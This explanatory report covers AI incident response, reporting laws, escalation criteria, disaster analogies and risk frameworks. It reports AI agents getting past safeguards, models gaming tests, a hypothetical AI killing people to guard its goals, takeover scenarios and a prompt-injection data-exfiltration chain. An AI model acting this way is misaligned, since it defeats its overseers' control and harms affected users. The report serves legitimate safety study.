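The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits set by its operator. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A control incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

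This definition describes the trigger instead of the harm, so a company can apply it before anybody knows how much damage the agent did. But it covers only some triggers. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into sending out customers' records, the incident does not count, because the agencies consider the agent to have been following instructions. The Dutch benefits model would not count either, because it scored families as the tax authority intended. The agencies also leave severity scores for future work, so companies still have no common scale for ranking control incidents.

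Replaying an incident before restarting is a sensible precaution, but it tests only the route the agent has already used. OpenAI's agents found a new route within two days of the July restart. The agencies also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, which is more likely to find routes that no agent has used yet.

About half of the roughly 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, according to an executive of the security company Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He objects that the practices are for developers, not potential victims. The objection is partly fair, since the agencies tell developers to warn affected organisations and set up a channel for incoming reports, but offer those organisations little help in protecting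 themselves. Mitiga sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this gap.

NIST is also working on broader guidance. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST announced the resulting report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, but has set no deadlines.

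ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop also identified practical problems with applying ordinary computer security procedures to agents. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several online services, so responders may have to revoke its credentials as well. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can behave differently under similar conditions. The records they need may belong to a supplier whose contract does not require it to share them.

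### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, which must be death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems normally have 15 days to report such an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

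California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) criticises both laws for mostly requiring harm before a company has to report. Under its reading of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know within an hour that somebody copied the weights but never learn what the thief did with them. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which can be reportable under SB 53 without confirmed harm.

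The World Health Organization's rules on outbreaks require governments to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. Gomez and colleagues argue for similar triggers in AI when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm.

The thresholds also leave gaps. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, which is easy to check but far above most incidents. The EU's category of fundamental rights is much wider, but a company would first have to work out which obligations apply and what a breach of each would look like in its data. EU rules for financial firms use several lower thresholds that a firm can check during an incident, including 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000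 in losses.

Reporting an incident is also separate from responding to it. A report that arrives after 15 days can help other companies avoid the same fault, but it will rarely help contain an agent that finished acting within an afternoon.

### The stress test of escalation criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They had set these out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. An assessor works through eight questions:

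1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude its field, as they may for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, or a developer losing control? If so, the assessor escalates it immediately.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the assessor treats them as a group.
5. What kind of harm did it do, and did the harm reach level 4 ("severe") or level 5 ("catastrophic")?
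6. Does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Did it do permanent damage in one country that has effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The team applied these questions to ten documented incidents and then varied the details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Outcome | Meaning | Incidents |
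|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | Countries should share information or offer support | Exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an agent's public attack on a software maintainer |
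| Discard | No international response | Alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe incidents with a clear link to AI, such as the hacking campaign. This is encouraging, but it does not measure accuracy, because the team had no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. Some of the ten cases also overlap, since the planted propaganda and the influence campaigns share an entry in the AI Incident Database. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently.

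One of the discarded cases reveals the most about preparedness. OpenAI's systems had allegedly flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company did not tell the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The case was excluded at the first question of the criteria because AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. That is reasonable for a test of AI incidents, but it means that a serious failure to act on a warning can trigger no response. Gomez and colleagues also left out the time to detection, on the grounds that it describes the monitoring and not the incident.

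### Harm that accumulates and harm that never stops

At its peak, Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that one such image might rate level 2 or 3 for severity. A rule that considers each image separately and requires level 4 would therefore never apply, however many images users make. Financial firms in the EU already have to count computer incidents with the same root cause together, and the fourth question applies this idea to AI.

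Gomez and colleagues say that grouping the images allowed the deepfakes and the psychological harm to pass the severity threshold, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, and the criteria include no method for combining categories. On a strict reading, the severity test would therefore not have escalated either case.

Psychological harm to chatbot users raises another difficulty because it has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call it a standing condition. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about twice as many show signs of suicidal planning. Gomez and colleagues cite the 0.07 per cent figure as if it covered risk factors for suicidal thoughts as well. Neither figure measures how many people the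 chatbot harmed, since some would have been ill anyway.

Under a rule designed for single events, either continuing harm counts as an incident, so the alarm is always on and officials learn to ignore it, or it doesn't count and the alarm never goes off. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for unusual changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, of whom 0.10 per cent, or 10,000, normally show signs of severe distress. The developer must file a report if the share stays above 0.12 per cent for two weeks. If a new version raised the share to 0.14 per cent, or 14,000 people, for that long, the developer would have to report it even though nobody could identify a single conversation as the incident.

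Whoever chooses the baseline decides how much harm counts as normal. If the developer resets it every year, the share could grow by 10 per cent a year without crossing the limit, doubling in a little over seven years. A fixed baseline would prevent this. Companies would also need to measure the same thing in the same way, which they do not do now.

Better data from developers would not be enough for every kind of incident. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them.

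### What exercises can test

In a tabletop exercise, people who would handle an emergency talk through a scenario and decide what they would do. CISA ran two on AI security in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry. Scale AI hosted the second, about an incident in the financial sector, in San Francisco in September.

In January 2025, CISA published the main result of the exercises, a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents. The playbook explains what companies can report and what CISA can do with that information, but not how quickly the participants recognised or contained the simulated incidents. The exercises therefore offer little public evidence of how well the playbook works.

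Shorter exercises can still reveal basic faults. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. Even in an hour, participants could discover that two managers each expect the other to order a shutdown, or that nobody has the supplier's telephone number. Such an exercise might have alerted OpenAI and the Australian government to the missing contact in the Medicare case.

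A tabletop exercise cannot show how much harm a plan would avert, because whoever writes the scenario decides how fast the AI system acts. If the scenario allows an hour before any damage, a team that needs 50 minutes to respond will succeed, but it would fail if the limit were 20 minutes. Participants also know from the start that something is wrong, whereas in a real incident noticing the problem may be the hardest part.

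A technical drill is better evidence than a discussion exercise because it also tests the equipment. Staff could start some harmless agents, have one break a rule at an unannounced time, measure how long it takes to stop them all, and check whether any agent still holds a working password. The drill still covers only the failures that somebody thought to simulate.

### Having a plan and being able to act on it

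A company could adopt all ten American practices on paper and still respond slowly. Health preparedness scores that relied heavily on published documents failed to predict early pandemic outcomes, and a checklist of AI policies could fail for the same reason. Evaluators would learn more by asking who is authorised to stop a system, how fast they can do it, and whether they have practised.

| Question | Evidence of a plan | Evidence of capacity |
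|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the system? | A policy names a role | The person on duty has the access and need not ask permission |
| How fast? | A target time | Times measured in drills, including at night |
| Have they practised? | A schedule of exercises | Dated results and a list of faults since repaired |

Who has the authority to shut down an AI system can affect the harm from an incident as much as the technology does. Suppose an agent copies one customer's file every minute. The monitor needs 5 minutes to raise an alarm, an engineer needs 10 to confirm it, an executive needs 60 to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes 5, so the agent copies 80 files. If the engineer can order the shutdown without approval, the agent copies 20 files, with the same staff and software.

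Automatic shutdown would be faster still, but false alarms make it disruptive. In Anthropic's 141,006 test runs, six of which involved intrusions, a monitor that wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 1,000 would have raised about 141 false alarms, or more than 20 for every real intrusion. A company that stopped all its work each time would soon weaken the monitor or switch it off. Pausing one agent disrupts much less work, so staff can do it on weaker evidence.

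Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, says that an organisation may have to suspend far more than necessary if it cannot see which part of an AI system has failed. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to decide beforehand what they can isolate without breaking their service and what doing nothing would cost. He thinks this preparation, rather than speed, is why teams respond well. This is a practitioner's judgement rather than a measured result, but it fits the example of the engineer and the executive.

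### Spending on prevention and on joint response

AI companies' safety policies focus on prevention, such as testing models' abilities and restricting their release and use. In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that companies neglect the capacity to respond together when prevention fails, because each company pays the full cost of its contribution while everyone shares the benefits.

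Suppose ten companies could each spend $10 million on a shared response centre, and each contribution would avert $30 million of losses, spread evenly among the ten. A company that contributes alone pays $10 million and saves itself $3 million, so it would rather not contribute. If all ten contribute, each pays $10 million and saves $30 million. Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent coordinating bodies, based on arrangements in nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and critical infrastructure.

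The argument is sound, but it does not show that response is worse funded than prevention. Companies also have too little reason to prevent harm when most of it would fall on outsiders. And they have some private reasons to cooperate, since one company's disaster could bring stricter laws for all of them. Showing that joint response is more neglected than prevention would require figures for what companies spend on each.

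The case for spending on prevention first is good when harm is fast or irreversible. Suppose an incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cost $100 million, for an expected annual loss of $10 million. If 80 per cent of the damage occurs before anyone can react, even a perfect response saves an average of only $2 million a year, while halving the chance of the incident saves $5 million. Responders also cannot recover every copy of stolen model weights or undo a death.

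*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, prioritizes preventing society from becoming vulnerable to AI systems that people cannot control. It recommends limiting where developers deploy advanced systems and which tools and permissions those systems get. Companies can apply these limits now, without first solving the harder problem of making a model's aims reliable. The playbook also includes emergency response, in case the limits are not enough.

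The case for response is strongest when nobody can predict the trigger. A team that can quickly revoke an agent's credentials can use that ability against many kinds of failure, whereas a filter against one kind of attack does not stop another. In a 2025 report for The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, Nguyen distinguishes incidents, emergencies and crises, and proposes crisis preparedness as a goal of AI governance. Japan AISI also assumes that incidents are inevitable.

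In practice, the budgets for prevention and response overlap. A system that automatically blocks an agent's connection to an unknown website prevents an intrusion if it acts in time and limits one if it acts late. Rehearsals can also reveal weaknesses that engineers then fix. Still, a company that has to choose should put prevention first where a fast agent could do irreversible damage. It can often improve its response at little cost by authorizing the person on duty to stop the system.

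## Whether findings from disasters apply to AI

The well-documented AI incidents are too few and too different from one another to show how much preparedness reduces harm. The case for preparing therefore relies largely on evidence from floods, earthquakes and other disasters, and on an argument from analogy:

1. In disasters, the harm from an event of a given size varies greatly with exposure, vulnerability and response.
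2. AI incidents do harm in the same way, because a trigger event reaches people and systems that somebody could have protected better.
3. No difference between AI systems and natural hazards is large enough to cancel the effect of that protection.
4. Therefore, preparedness can greatly change the harm from an AI failure of a given size.

Even if the argument is sound, preparedness may not matter more than the trigger. That also depends on how much AI triggers vary in severity, which nobody can yet measure.

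### The case for the analogy

Disaster research supports the claim that protection affects harm, at least for events of a familiar size. The support is weaker for events much larger than the last one, because in the pairs of floods and droughts, ordinary improvements in protection rarely offset the increase in size. If AI capabilities grow faster than institutions can prepare, AI incidents will increasingly resemble those unprecedented events.

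In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that AI and other threats to humanity's survival do harm in the same way as disasters. They criticize researchers of such threats for concentrating on single dramatic events that lead directly to extinction. They treat the risk as a product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, so a minor event could start the collapse of a fragile society.

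Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by their origin. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from inaction, carelessness or deliberate choice. For example, an intelligence agency may keep quiet about a software flaw so that it can exploit it later, which leaves everyone who uses the software vulnerable. Laws can do little about the need for food, but they can do a good deal to stop agencies from keeping such flaws secret.

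Their work is conceptual and measures none of these factors. Their categories also overlap for AI, which they classify as a hazard, as an exposure and, when it is misaligned, as a deliberate vulnerability.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three successive layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover. The probability of extinction from a given threat is

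p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the threat gets past prevention, g is the probability that it then gets past the response, and e is the probability that it then kills everybody.

With c = 0.1, g = 0.5 and e = 0.02, p is 0.001. Halving any of the three halves p, but equal absolute reductions have different effects. Lowering c by 0.05 halves p, while lowering g by 0.05 reduces it by only a tenth.

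Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise spending money where it cuts a layer's chance of failing by the largest proportion. Because each layer becomes harder to improve as spending on it rises, a large budget should usually cover all three layers. The exception is a layer that is almost certain to fail. For example, nobody could keep the damage local once a large asteroid had hit the Earth, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

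They apply the scheme to a hypothetical AI agent that kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals.

| Layer | How the agent gets past it |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Nobody foresaw that the algorithm could behave this way |
| Response | One improvement makes the agent much more powerful, which leaves few chances to intervene |
| Resilience | The agent deliberately pursues survivors and can anticipate their plans |

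The scheme leaves out interactions between the layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, could slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment.

Tegan Maharaj, an AI researcher with a background in ecology, makes a more practical case in the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, based on expert judgement rather than research results. Maharaj says that avoiding every AI disaster might have seemed possible in 2016 but no longer does, and recommends AI-free areas, human backups for automated work, warning systems, drills and quarantine procedures, at every level from the individual to the country. Maharaj prefers measures with few side effects and warns that alignment research can also make AI systems more capable.

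### How AI systems differ from natural hazards

Unlike an earthquake, an AI agent can search for weaknesses by trying one route after another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting through at least once. This ability to adapt makes the trigger more important and a safeguard's past record less reliable. It also makes fast responders more valuable, provided they can keep up with the agent. Crime, war and epidemics are closer comparisons than earthquakes in this respect.

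Shared models can fail in many places at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI software that fails at each hospital on one day in 100, and a regional team can help five hospitals a day. If the failures are independent, an average of about one hospital a day needs help, and more than five need it on the same day only about once in five years. If every hospital uses the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all 100 need help on one day in 100, and the team can help only five of them.

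The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but outside help is nearly useless in the second because neighbouring hospitals are in the same trouble. Shared models therefore increase the reach of a trigger and weaken the response, which makes each hospital's own fallback more important. However, a supplier can sometimes correct every copy of a model at once, while a city's buildings have to be repaired individually.

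AI failures may also happen faster than people can respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite sudden jumps in share prices that researchers linked to trading algorithms, though a later study attributed most of the jumps to single large orders. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that responders may get faster as technology improves.

Disaster research can be relevant even to very fast AI failures, because earthquakes also bring down buildings before rescuers can act. The evidence from Kobe and Gujarat concerns how people had constructed buildings, not how quickly help arrived. If AI failures are very fast, that is a reason to favour safeguards over response, but it does not show that the size of the trigger determines the harm.

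Developers control the trigger of an AI incident, and this is the difference from natural disasters that most favours working on the trigger. Nobody can lower an earthquake's magnitude, so disaster planners have to concentrate on buildings, warnings and evacuation. A developer can decide how capable to make a system, what permissions to give it and whether to release it. Reducing the trigger's severity may therefore be the best use of a developer's money, even if preparedness affects harm as much in AI incidents as in earthquakes.

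But most organisations are not developers. A hospital that buys an AI service has little control over how the model behaves, and a company attacked by somebody else's agent has none. Hugging Face, for example, could no more control OpenAI's agents than it could the weather. Disaster research is therefore a better guide for these organisations than for developers. Developers can learn more from nuclear power and aviation, where operators also control the source of the danger.

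Finally, AI lacks a long record of repeated events. When they wrote *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) knew of no widely publicised disaster caused by AI. They listed smaller incidents instead, such as the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018. The Dutch benefits scandal arguably qualifies as a disaster, but the risk model was only one of its causes.

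A record without catastrophes gives limited reassurance. If none of 1,000 independent incidents were catastrophic, the true share of catastrophes could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of incidents). Even this limit assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful while developers keep releasing more capable models. The record is too short to show whether the severity of the trigger or the preparedness of institutions matters more. With so little evidence, there is a stronger case for measures that work against many kinds of trigger, such as manual backups.

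### The argument that no response could suffice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the analogy for the most capable systems. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they think nobody knows how to make such a system's aims match human interests. They conclude that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, it will kill everyone.

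Their argument depends on two periods, which they call Before and After. People can still correct or stop a badly behaved AI system in the first period, while in the second, one or more systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align a system Before, but the alignment must still hold After, in conditions they could not safely test. *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reproduces part of this argument from the book's supporting material.

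If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everybody is exposed and vulnerable, and the response averts nothing, so the system's capability and aims determine the outcome. In the formula for extinction, g and e would both be close to 1, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would also advise spending almost everything on prevention. Liu and colleagues accept that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for the very largest hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. The dispute is therefore mainly about what AI systems will be able to do rather than how risk works.

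The argument rules out relying on detecting and containing a superintelligence after the trigger. It still allows for safeguards that people put in place beforehand, such as alignment research, limits on training and a ban on superintelligence. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was asking only for a significant chance that anybody would survive. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

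An article in Lawfare argues that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anybody builds the first superhuman system. What happens before then affects how much people can learn from smaller failures. An AI system with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful rivals later. A failed attempt would give people a warning and perhaps time to prepare.

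Such a warning might not be enough. One contributor to the discussion in *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that a weak system might make a premature attempt, but still considers a system with a 95 per cent chance of success a new situation. A safeguard that stopped the weak system might fail against the strong one.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a standard case for AI doom, and their main complaint in *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* is that this case cannot be falsified. They have a business interest in AI, but the complaint has some force, because nobody can directly test whether a system that does not yet exist would defeat every response. Researchers can, however, test whether current systems evade monitoring and how often people stop them in time.

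The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's agents got past several safeguards, but Hugging Face still detected and removed them. The agents were not trying to destroy the company or to survive, so the outcome is weak evidence about a more capable system with worse aims.

### Different barriers for different pathways

Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) that a civilisation-scale catastrophe requires both a triggering mechanism with large enough effects and an inadequate response from the safeguards. For the loss to be permanent, survival or recovery must also fail. Which barriers matter most depends on how the catastrophe begins.

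| Pathway | How it can begin | Barriers that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system | The system pursues aims its designers did not intend | Alignment, testing, containment, intervention |
| Misuse | The system does what a harmful user asks | Limits on access and on the user's means of acting |
| Organisational failure or competition | A company deploys a system without adequate safeguards, perhaps because it expects rivals to do so | Authorisation, incentives, coordination between companies |

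Yudkowsky and Soares's argument mostly concerns the first row. Better alignment might not prevent misuse, since a system that faithfully follows its user's wishes will also follow harmful ones.

The claim that a catastrophe requires an inadequate response is close to true by definition, because an adequate response would have prevented the catastrophe. The claim therefore cannot show whether the trigger or preparedness matters more, and Yudkowsky and Soares could accept it without changing their conclusion. Sienicki and Sienicki also do not estimate how likely any pathway is. They warn that shared models and infrastructure could make several safeguards fail together (a common-cause failure), but they do not measure how often this happens.

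Their most useful warning for this comparison is that preparedness can look harmful to an analyst who counts only the catastrophes that still happen. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance of a catastrophe from which humanity recovers and a 1 per cent chance of one from which it does not. Better safeguards lower these chances to 3 per cent and 0.8 per cent. Total risk falls from 10 to 3.8 per cent, but the share of possible catastrophes from which humanity would recover also falls, from 90 to 79 per cent. Tol explained his result on tax revenue and deaths in a similar way.

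Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring narrower quantities, such as the probability of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time and the probability of stopping it once it is detected. If these were 0.9 and 0.8, people would stop the behaviour in 72 per cent of cases. Researchers could estimate such probabilities with current systems, but the results might not hold for more capable ones.

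The comparison with disasters fits worst where there is no sudden event. People could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they permanently lose control of society's direction, even while remaining healthy and prosperous. Emergency plans would not help, because there might never be a moment when anyone declared an emergency. People would instead have to protect their ability to reverse each decision.

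### Whether safeguards encourage wider deployment

Strong safeguards can increase exposure if they lead companies to deploy AI more widely, much as levees may encourage people to build behind them. For example, a company that considers a model too dangerous to release without a filter may reasonably release it with one.

Suppose an AI service does 10 units of harm per million uses and a filter reduces this to 1. If the company then expands from 1 million uses to 4 million, total harm is 4 units when the filter works and 40 when it fails, compared with 10 before the filter. The average would exceed 10 only if the filter failed more than a sixth of the time. The filter and the expansion together would usually lower the average harm, but they would make the worst case four times as bad.

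Liu and colleagues give a comparable example from New Orleans. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding the city and gave residents incentives to return, although the city remained unsafe even with better defences. People had cultural and economic reasons to accept the danger, just as companies have commercial reasons to accept risks from AI. Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical remedy may give politicians an excuse to avoid harder reforms.

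This evidence makes the effect plausible but does not show that it is common in AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that operators may give a system broad access because that makes it more useful, which could happen with or without new safeguards. A company may also add a safeguard because it already plans to expand a system's use, in which case the safeguard did not cause the expansion. A fair test would compare how quickly companies expand the use and permissions of similar systems with and without a new safeguard.

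Exposure to AI is in principle easier to reverse than exposure to disasters, because companies can withdraw an AI system much faster than a city can move its residents. But customers may come to depend on the system, and Maharaj argues that people will probably not use an off switch when doing so is too disruptive, unless they have kept a working human backup. A hospital that still has staff who can admit patients on paper could switch off a faulty admissions system within minutes, while one that had dismissed those staff might leave it running.

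## Using the findings in AI risk assessment

In risk assessments, developers examine the AI system closely but give much less attention to where people will use it and who will respond when it fails. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a hospital admissions system would usually know how well it performs in tests, but not which hospitals still have staff who can admit patients on paper.

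### Capability thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most capable models in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. Developers test new models before release and compare the results with the thresholds. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices this level of help with biological weapons.

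These tests estimate the size of the trigger, and the threshold determines which safeguards the developer adds. Exposure, vulnerability and response have little influence on the result. A model that can find flaws in old hospital software could get the same rating whether hospitals fix them within a day or a year.

Developers have good reason to concentrate on the model, because they control it. However, capability tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* points out that tests also give only a lower limit on a model's capabilities, because failing to make a model do something does not prove that it can't.

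The thresholds are also hard to compare. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that companies define and test them differently, and cites a finding that no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that companies often leave unclear whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model in a particular situation. For example, a model that can automate attacks on well-defended targets for an expert may be of little use to a novice. Most frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI models instead of with what people can do without AI, so risk can rise a little with every release without any one model looking much riskier than the last.

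Developers do publish some information about incident response. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) combines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with laws, risk reports and system cards (developers' reports on new models) to describe a typical AI company that uses agents internally to write code. These sources give plenty of detail about access controls, isolation and monitoring, but little about who is in charge. They specify who may expand a system's deployment, but not who may reduce it or who reports incidents. They also mention the power to pause or restrict a system without specifying who holds it. Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring agents by reviewing each session after it ends, which may be too late to stop an incident.

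Carlucci and colleagues stress that these are gaps in public documents and that the companies may have filled them internally. The gaps still matter because an outside assessor cannot tell which companies have a duty officer.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

Gandhi and colleagues designed their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to supply the missing information about the conditions in which people will use AI. It assesses a country, although an assessor could adapt it to a city or an industry. The assessor first chooses a risk, because a country may be well protected against cyber attacks and badly protected against biological ones, and then looks for evidence of three capacities:

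- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm.
- Coping capacity covers the resources for responding and recovering immediately after a shock.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies that make harm less likely or less severe.

Coping capacity is close to preparedness, while adaptive capacity also includes safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The assessor cannot measure any of the three directly, so they choose indicators for each.

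| Capacity | Indicators for cyber attacks | Indicators for chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services, past attacks | Population health, hospital capacity, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping | Incident tracking, number of security professionals, how many users install security updates | Emergency plans, trained responders, stocks of medicines |
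| Adaptive | Training of future specialists, security standards, AI literacy | Screening of DNA orders, long-term planning, sharing of information about threats |

The assessor then fills in the indicators from statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement and can combine them into a score or a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues left out loss of control over AI systems because they thought it was not yet defined clearly enough to assess.

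Applying the framework to Australia with public data produced some conflicting results. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health-care capacity in the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, but it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in OECD countries. An international cybersecurity index placed Australia in its top tier, but only 15 per cent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Both rankings may give more weight to good plans and laws than to what they achieve.

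Gandhi and colleagues could not say whether Australia's resilience was adequate, mainly because they had not defined how much resilience is enough and had not collected comparable data for other countries. In the data they used, 30.5 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyber attack, compared with an OECD average of 19.5 per cent. That could mean that Australia is more vulnerable or that its businesses are better at noticing attacks. Ranking countries would not show whether Australia is well prepared, because even the fifth-best country may be badly prepared if every country is. Gandhi and colleagues therefore did not calculate an overall score and only listed possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better government cybersecurity.

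A performance standard would be a more useful baseline than a ranking of countries. For example, a government could require hospitals to show in drills that they can admit patients on paper within an hour of losing their computers. The results would be meaningful even if no other country had measured the same thing.

Much of the data on chemical and biological risk came from the GHS Index, whose ability to predict deaths from COVID-19 is disputed. Its scores appear under all three capacities, and a score of 100 per cent for communicating risks counts towards both coping and adaptive capacity. If the index mainly measures a country's general capacity, as the pandemic studies suggest, an assessor who adds up the three capacities will count much of the same strength several times.

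Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to adjust safeguards, for instance by making a model refuse more requests where cyber resilience is low. This would work better for local harm than for cross-border attacks, because a criminal in a well-defended country could use the less restricted model there to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

### Extending the framework to companies

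In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to assess how the decisions of companies that supply AI agents affect other people's ability to withstand agent failures. Four of their 16 indicators concern vulnerability, four concern coping capacity and eight concern adaptive capacity. For example, a company increases vulnerability when it lets widely used agents act without approval, and increases coping capacity when it gives customers a quick way to stop the agents.

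The method was tested on 21 public documents from Microsoft, where a search with 306 keywords led to 142 relevant passages. The documents were strongest on resilience measures that fit the company's products, such as controls on agents' identity and permissions, capability tests, and defensive security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could conflict with its commercial interests, such as fixed limits on risk, emergency shutdown, remedies for people harmed by agents, and disclosure of incidents.

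Simons and colleagues describe Microsoft's profile as dominated by adaptive capacity, probably in part because half of their indicators measure it. The number of passages for an indicator is also a poor guide to commitment. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, more than any other indicator, and correction of errors had 15, yet the researchers found Microsoft's commitments on fixed limits and remedies weak.

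An assessment of public documents can show only what a company says it does. Nobody has yet checked whether two assessors would score the same passages alike, or whether companies with better profiles have fewer or milder incidents. Simons and colleagues suggest using incident databases to check the latter, but these databases rarely record how much people use a system.

### One hazard, two methods

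Probabilistic risk assessment and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Nancy Leveson's hazard analysis method, both include safeguards and response, but in different ways. Either could be used to analyze the risk that an AI agent sends confidential data to an outsider.

A probabilistic assessment follows the chain of events from the system's abilities to the harm. In an example from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, an agent answers questions using a store of documents that accepts outside material. An attacker adds a document with hidden instructions. The agent retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends out data. The assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of such a chain in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, because there are no failure statistics to support more precise estimates. The assessor also records the evidence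 and assumptions behind each estimate so that others can challenge them.

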